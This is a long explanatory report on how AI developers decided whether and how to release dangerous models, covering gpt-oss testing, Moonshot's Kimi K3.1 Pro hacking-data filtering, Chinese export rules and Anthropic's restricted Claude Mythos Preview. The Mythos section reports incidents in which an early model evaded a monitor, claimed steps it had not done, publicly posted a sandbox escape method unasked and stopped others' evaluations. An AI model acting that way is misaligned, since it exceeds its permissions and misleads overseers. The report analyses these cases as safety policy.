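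The researchers tested whether such an adversary could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's frontier safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. The hacking version did not beat o3 on any test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The hacking version failed mostly for reasons not specific to hacking, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands, and extra hacking practice did not fix this.

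A test like this can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that putting the filtered text back might have raised the scores. An adversary can also keep trying for years, using methods that nobody had in 2025.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. It gave them a draft of the paper, some unpublished details and a one-hour session for questions. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked highly urgent. It published its reasons for declining the other three. One of those three recommendations was to stop counting a test of laboratory troubleshooting towards the threshold, because the test covered the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping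 the test would leave a major gap.

This process was more open than the one for GPT-2, where outsiders commented on drafts of the announcement. But the three reviewers' role was to improve the testing, while OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group assessed the results. The group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, even after the hostile training.

### Compared with what?

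OpenAI also asked about marginal risk, meaning whether gpt-oss would make open models significantly more dangerous in biology than they already were. Suppose the best open model answers 60% of a set of hazardous questions and a new one answers 62%. The new model can provide a good deal of potentially dangerous information, but its release adds only two percentage points to what anyone can already get from a downloadable model. Withholding it would deprive legitimate users of some benefit and barely hinder someone planning a poisoning.

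The result depends on which models are already available, and that changed during OpenAI's assessment. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and SecureBio found that the hostile version of gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison, found them competitive with the hostile version of gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell because two other companies had released their models, not because gpt-oss had become safer.

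The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more believable. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss for harm but tested the other models without further training, using only prompts designed to get around their refusals. An adversary could presumably have trained those models for harm too.

Small increases in risk add up when every developer reasons this way. Ten releases that each add three points will raise a score from 50 to 80, and each developer can truthfully say that it added very little. Bengio and colleagues warned of this problem in general terms, and Wallace and colleagues say their own method has it. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of open releases does not reach a dangerous level without any one release causing a clear jump.

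A fixed ceiling would prevent that, and OpenAI's High threshold was one. The ceiling conflicts with the marginal test only once someone else has published a model above the ceiling. Withholding a model at that point protects the public much less than withholding it earlier would have, but it still avoids raising the baseline for the next developer.

### Moonshot's filter

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services from 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It released them that day, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

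During development, Moonshot found hacking material in the model's mid-training text and reinforcement learning exercises. It removed this material and kept the general programming content, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

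To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. The internal test it used requires a model to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the scores of both versions. The DeepSeek and GLM scores come from Moonshot's table, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces. The Next Web reported the score of the predecessor, Kimi K3.

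| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% |

The filtering doubled the share of problems that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro is still useful to programmers, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a demanding test of coding agents. But the released model is also still very good at hacking. Without filtering, the new training would have added 57.5 points to Kimi K3's score, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain.

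So much ability probably survived for two reasons. Finding flaws in a program draws on many of the same skills as writing programs, and Moonshot was deliberately improving those skills. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so leaving material out of the later stages could not remove what K3 had already learned.

OpenAI's filtering of biology text seems to have had even less effect. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After researchers removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well on biology. Moonshot's comparison is better evidence because its two versions differed mainly in the filtering, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways.

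Filtering is therefore worth doing, but it is a poor condition of release because a developer can meet it and still publish a dangerous model. A better condition would be a score that the finished model must not exceed, even after someone has tried to train the ability back in. The 81% figure is for K3.1 Pro as Moonshot trained it, and further training might raise it. OpenAI's extra hacking training improved gpt-oss only a little, but gpt-oss was limited by its poor performance on long tasks, and K3.1 Pro is far better at those. Retraining K3.1 Pro would be expensive because of its size. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, too much for a home computer, but a well-funded gang or a government might still be able to afford it.

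### Three baselines for one model

How the release of K3.1 Pro looks depends on the baseline. It looks restrained compared with releasing the model's unfiltered twin. But it also gives anyone who can run K3.1 Pro a model that scores 48 points higher at hacking than Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July. If the baseline includes closed models, the release adds no hacking capability, because K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, a separate test, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 100.

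Moonshot's phrase "absolute frontier" suggests that it was comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. That is a lenient standard, because OpenAI can cut off people who use Astra for hacking, which Moonshot can't do once its weights are public. Other open models are a fairer comparison, and the DeepSeek model may be one, since DeepSeek usually publishes its weights. If it had published this model's weights by November, the filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of an existing open model to slightly below it, and so kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new high for open models on this test.

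The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a simulated 32-step attack against a deliberately vulnerable company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, given an initial foothold, the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Forkast dates the assessment to 23 July 2026 and the release of the weights to 27 July, which left little time to act on the findings.

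Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launching the model on its own servers. That gap could have served as a stage in a staged release, letting Moonshot watch what users did before it gave up control. But the company had already announced the release date for the weights, so a tester who found a serious problem would have had to persuade it to break a public promise.

### Who decided, and under which Chinese rules

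Press reports attribute the decision to Moonshot as a company, without naming a committee or executive. The government was also becoming involved. On 16 October, a week before the launch, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft rules would require a licence to export a model's weights if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. The rules would also ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering software flaws.

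The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but one part applied immediately and required exporters to register any listed technology before it left the country. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) lists the registration form's fields, including the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value. Someone who puts weights on a public website can hardly name the recipient. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

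Chinese companies acted as if it did. MiniMax said it had registered the open release of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek had also completed the procedure. The post names only those two companies, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), so it is unclear whether Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro before publishing it.

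The rules could have influenced both Moonshot's release date and its decision to filter. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies a reason to publish before the final version takes effect. Moonshot set its release date a week after the draft appeared. The restrictions on hacking tools also gave it a reason to filter. It must have started filtering well before 16 October, but it may have expected the restrictions, because officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year. Moonshot may also have been sincerely concerned about misuse.

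Beijing's motives are also mixed. The commerce ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control and preventing attacks on critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026), but ChinaTalk reads the rules on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences. If licences really are automatic, the government will learn what companies publish but won't stop much of it.

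### The case for openness

Researchers can inspect an open model, alter it, and return to the same version years later, whereas a company that sells access through a server may withdraw its model at any time. Open weights also help people far from the leading laboratories. Özcan and colleagues cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also surged. They concede that there are few studies of what advanced open models contribute to the economy, and they argue partly by analogy with older open-source software.

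Moonshot argues that open weights help security by letting more organisations use a strong model to inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The argument is reasonable, but the owners of neglected systems are also the slowest to install repairs, so attackers with the same model may reach those systems first.

Open weights can also restrain prices, because other companies can host the same model. Moonshot has limited this by requiring a separate agreement with any company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year. Most people cannot run a model of this size, so they will use Moonshot's service or a licensed host's. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* made the same point about the model's predecessor. The article also quotes an analyst who calls an open model "a powerful distribution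 strategy", and Moonshot has commercial as well as public-spirited reasons for openness.

Independence is the strongest argument for open weights, at least for models that people can afford to run. A hospital with its own copy of gpt-oss does not have to send patients' records to a supplier, and it keeps the model if the supplier raises its prices or closes. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations. The French company Mistral presents open weights as a way for its country to avoid depending on foreign AI. Users have this independence because nobody can recall the weights, so a safeguard that let the developer switch off every copy would remove it.

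### Meta's change of position

Meta had been the leading American advocate of openness. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and in April 2025 the company released Llama 4 with open weights. Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework. The framework does not commit Meta to publishing one.

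On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. He had moved from defending openness as a general policy to deciding model by model. This is closer to the approach Özcan and colleagues favor, but they want the evidence for each decision to follow a common standard, and his letter included no test that outsiders could apply.

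### A proposal for tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded agreed risk thresholds but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet the people who use their data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting with the model without receiving its weights. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and the tests.

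Under the present system, one company can judge a capability too dangerous to publish while another publishes something similar with hardly any testing. The tiers would remove this inconsistency. If their thresholds were absolute, they would also end the argument over baselines. OpenAI applied its own threshold to gpt-oss, and Moonshot followed its own aim with K3.1 Pro, but neither model had to pass a common test.

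The middle tier is the weakest, because one leak like Stable Diffusion's is enough to make a model available to everyone. The sandbox avoids this but removes some of the freedom that makes open weights useful. Competitors may also copy a closed model through its public service. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the government test results lend some support to this allegation.

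A tier system also needs nearly every capable developer to join, since a single one that stays out can publish what the others withhold. Özcan and colleagues recognise that safety institutes in different countries have different priorities and that existing safety frameworks are voluntary. The UK institute put open models six to ten months behind the best closed ones at the start of 2025. It has since found a smaller gap and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the thresholds are to have any effect, some models will eventually exceed all of them, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have to do without those models.

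## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected partners

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it checked the model against a threshold in its frontier safety framework, the written policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, but its framework did not require the restriction.

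### How a framework leads to a decision

The company first describes a threat, such as an amateur making a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that threat significantly worse, and tests its models to see whether they reach it. If one does, the company must add stronger safeguards, and a named person must approve going ahead. The table gives an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), except for the row on tests, which comes from the company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

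| Step | Anthropic's rule on known chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Threat | People with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Threshold | The model can significantly help them |
| Test | Probing by experts, trials with volunteers, and automated tests of knowledge and skill |
| Safeguard | Filters on requests and answers, vetting of users who need an exemption, rewards for reporting ways round the filters, and protection of the weights against theft |
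| Approver | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |

Testing is the hardest step. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. A framework therefore also needs a rule for when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

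### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards in case of doubt

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a set of basic protections that included training the models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic's policy called for ASL-3 if a model reached certain thresholds, or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was far enough below them.

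Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing them after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it expected that a model in the near future might need them.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get a model to give long chains of dangerous instructions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast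 data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are a very large file, so this limit slows down a thief and makes the theft more likely to be caught.

This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because the company has to show that a model is safe enough for weaker protections. It also caused Anthropic little disruption. The company still released the model on time, the classifiers added only moderately to its computing costs, and it could remove the protections later if they proved unnecessary. A company that was equally unsure whether its model had crossed a threshold requiring a halt would have a much stronger incentive to decide that it had not.

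A company can also change the standard it has to meet. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic (2026) lists the change as a minor revision, but a skilled employee is one of the more plausible people to steal a model's weights.

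### What changed in version 3

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a thoroughly rewritten third version. The new version drops what Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. People had reasonably taken that commitment to mean that Anthropic would halt if it could not build the safeguards in time.

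Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found nobody could yet reliably stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights.

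The new policy keeps two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a halt would hurt the company most but might also benefit everyone else most.

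The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because from its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They add that the old rule gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could be very expensive. They came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise nobody would keep. But they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

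In exchange, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover internally deployed models that pose significant extra risks and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. This is more than other companies publish. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and the policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

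Version 3 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns AI that greatly speeds up research, but none concerns hacking. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as an ability Anthropic was assessing, though never as a formal threshold. Anthropic removed the reference in version 3 without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI did have a hacking threshold.

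### A 24-hour review before internal use

On the day version 3 of its policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Neither the policy nor the system card connects the two events. But Anthropic had already seen signs during training that the model would be unusually strong, and was worried enough to try something new.

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, the company first kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while only a small group tested whether it might damage Anthropic's systems from inside. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen kinds of test at once. For instance, they replayed a week of real requests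 from Anthropic's programmers and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights.

The model refused to steal the weights, and the testers found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own. But they found that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden task undetected by a monitoring system, and that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not. They recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leadership agreed.

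The review missed the worst behaviour. In the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a simulated user in a test asked an early version to break out of a secure computer and message the researcher in charge. It broke out and emailed the researcher, then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations that other people were running, despite warnings to be careful.

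Anthropic concluded that a one-day review was too short to find rare behaviour that appears mostly in long tasks. The small group of testers also could not try the model in as many settings as the whole staff would. All the most severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic believes its later training greatly reduced the problem. It plans to repeat the review for future models.

The 24-hour review is still a rare published example of a company treating internal deployment as a separate decision. Anthropic could have withdrawn staff access to the model at any time, but it could not be sure of retrieving details that the model had posted online.

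### What Mythos Preview could do to software

Once staff were using the model, Anthropic found that it could discover zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and often write working attacks on them with little human help. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes several of these flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

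Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, which no other frontier model had done. The attack would take an expert over ten hours. The network had weak defences, and nobody was trying to stop the attack. The model failed a different simulation involving industrial control systems and, in another test, found no new way to escape a secure environment that was properly configured and up to date.

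### A decision the policy did not require

Anthropic says in the system card that these findings led it to limit the model to a small number of partners. It adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had applied all four thresholds and judged that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

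Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to the public without breaking its policy, but it chose to limit access to selected partners. Version 3.1 of the policy, published five days before Anthropic announced the model, had clarified that the company remained free to pause development or take similar measures even when the policy did not require them.

The policy may lack a hacking threshold partly because of how it defines "catastrophic". It uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A large cyberattack could easily meet the legal framework's definition without coming near the policy's.

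Even the existing thresholds required a lot of judgment to apply. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed the threshold for novel weapons, because they make experts more productive in general and so provide "significant help". It argued that the threshold was meant for much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and it revised the wording in May. That interpretation seems right, but Anthropic was interpreting and rewriting a rule that applied to a model it wanted to use.

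It is harder to hold a company to a discretionary decision. The release section of the card does not name who made the decision, and no rule set out what evidence would end the restriction. Anthropic said only that it needed safeguards able to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. A competitor with the same policy and model could have released it the next day and truthfully said it had followed its framework.

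### Who the partners were

Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The public had known of the model since 26 March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left draft blog posts about it in a public database. Before the announcement, Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials and given it to outside testers, including government organisations, METR and the research group Epoch AI.

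Reports of the number of partners differ because Anthropic counted them in several ways. The launch announcement names twelve organisations, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to "over 40" unnamed organisations. The two groups total slightly more than 50, which fits the "approximately 50" in Anthropic's later updates. News reports of about 40 partners probably left out the eleven named ones.

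On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That would bring the number of accepted organisations to about 200. Fewer may have been using the model in early June, because the new ones first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Partners use the model through Anthropic's servers or those of large cloud companies and do not receive the weights. The terms limit them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitors for misuse, such as writing self-spreading malware, but does not automatically block suspicious requests. Defenders often need to write an attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. Anthropic therefore relies on having chosen trustworthy partners.

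Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The programme therefore served both a public purpose and a commercial one. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". It may still have been a good decision, and its results matter more than Anthropic's motive in judging that.

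### Finding flaws and fixing them

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious (rated high or critical), and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic reported on 22 May, in its first update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws after about a month.

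Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code that many other programs rely on.

| Flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, at any level of seriousness | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
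| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, repaired | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, although the model had overrated many of them. Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and that much of this time was left. It also thought it had missed some unannounced repairs. A shortage of people also slowed the work. Many maintainers are volunteers, a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

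The delay continued past the 90 days. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, Anthropic had disclosed only 10% of the flaws it had discovered, and developers had fixed less than 1%. Garrity's percentages are shares of all the flaws discovered, whereas the earlier 14% is a share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. As a share of all 23,019 flaws, the 75 repairs in May would have been about 0.3%, so Garrity's lower figure does not mean that the share of repairs had collapsed since then. Even so, his figures suggest that most of the flaws the model had found still needed to be checked or repaired.

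By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, restricting the model favoured defenders because it gave them some time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, though they benefit only from the flaws they repair in that time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a tool within six to twelve months. By late July, an open model, Kimi K3, could already complete a simulated attack on a company network, though not reliably.

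Repairs can also help attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can work out what was wrong. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in Windows. People who find flaws usually wait about 45 days after a repair before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. This delay protects users much less if attackers can write an attack in half an hour.

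### Was the model exceptional?

Schneier rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also thought there was "something fishy" about the figures in the May update, which showed so many flaws and so few repairs. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving them the details.

The 90-day custom partly answers the complaint about secrecy, since publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of many of its findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to find another document with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can use the hash to check that the company had already written it down in April. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help.

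Other critics examined Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview had to turn crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found into working attacks. The test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences. Mythos Preview took full control in 72.4% of its attempts, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, and without them the figure fell below 5%. It still did better than Anthropic's earlier models.

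In another independent test, researchers tried eight open models, and all of them recognised one of the best-known flaws that Mythos had found. One of the models was very small and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The strength of this evidence depends on how much code the researchers showed the models, because recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

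The disagreement is smaller than it seems when finding flaws is separated from exploiting them. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, but it claimed that Mythos Preview found more sophisticated ones and was much better at turning them into attacks. Opus 4.6 had exploited the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also scored highest on two new academic tests of exploitation, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

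On this evidence, Mythos Preview was a clear advance in attacking software and perhaps a smaller one in finding flaws. That supports restricting it, because the more dangerous skill improved more. It also means that the defenders Anthropic left out could have done much of the same searching with models they already had. Anthropic reported that organisations had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

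### People who got in without permission

On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with contractors.

The damage was easier to limit than after the Stable Diffusion leak because the group had only used the model and did not have its weights. Anthropic could close the route they had used, but they would still know anything they had learned about a flaw. The incident also shows that selecting partners carefully is not enough, because people who were never selected can still gain access. Each organisation that joins adds accounts, employees and suppliers, and any of them might give an intruder a way in.

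### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. If they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.

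On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had the highly robust safeguards that a general release would need, yet it released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, since the same question can come from a defender or an attacker. The Fable 5 classifiers give up much of that precision, which most likely explains why Anthropic went ahead with the release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that would not carry out cybersecurity tasks at all, and Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to reduce false alarms.

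The design has a clear advantage over withholding the whole model, because most people want help with things like writing, research or ordinary programming and lose little if a weaker model answers the occasional question about security. Anthropic can also adjust the filters or change who is exempt from them. But the dangerous abilities are still in Fable 5, behind classifiers that someone may learn to bypass. Anyone could pay for access and start looking for a way round the filters, whereas outsiders first had to get access to Mythos Preview.

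A US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models within days. When the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. Later versions have kept the division. In November, Anthropic still limited Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, at about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Who was left out

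Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 partners were at most about a tenth of one per cent of that number. It chose the second group of partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

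Choosing large software suppliers is a reasonable way to use a small number of places, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Adding more partners would also have made another leak more likely. But the approach does little for a hospital or a city government that runs its own old software, because no large supplier will repair it. It also gave security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks a commercial advantage, since their smaller competitors could not get Mythos.

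The first eleven named partners were all based in the United States, though one of them, the Linux Foundation, is run internationally. Several large US banks tested the model in April after the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve urged them to. European banks had no access, and the French company Mistral began developing a model for them. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised Anthropic for limiting access. Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. The refusal is understandable, but people in China use much of the same software.

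Volunteer maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but for many of them Glasswing mainly meant more reports of flaws to repair. Independent researchers could not easily check Anthropic's claims about the model, much as outsiders in 2019 had trouble studying GPT-2.

One proposal is for developers to adopt Responsible Access Policies, which would set out in advance who may use a restricted model and on what terms, much as a frontier safety framework sets out how a company will handle dangerous abilities. For Mythos Preview, a useful policy would have explained how to apply, how Anthropic would choose between applicants, and what security they needed. It would also have given rejected applicants a reason and a way to appeal, as IBBIS partly does for its protein data, and stated what evidence would lead Anthropic to widen or end the restriction.

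Anthropic has since introduced some of this. On 6 October it opened a verification programme that security teams can apply to. The programme has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Two days later it began offering free scans to qualifying open-source projects. Nobody reviews the reports before the maintainers get them, so the scans may add to the maintainers' workload as well as help them.

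A written access policy would make favouritism easier to spot, but the company would still be choosing its own customers under rules it could rewrite, as it did with its thresholds. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best suited to run such work. Such a body would be better placed to hear appeals because it would not be selling the model. It would have to decide quickly, though, because if competitors catch up within six to twelve months, an applicant who waits half a year will have lost most of the benefit of early access.

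## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

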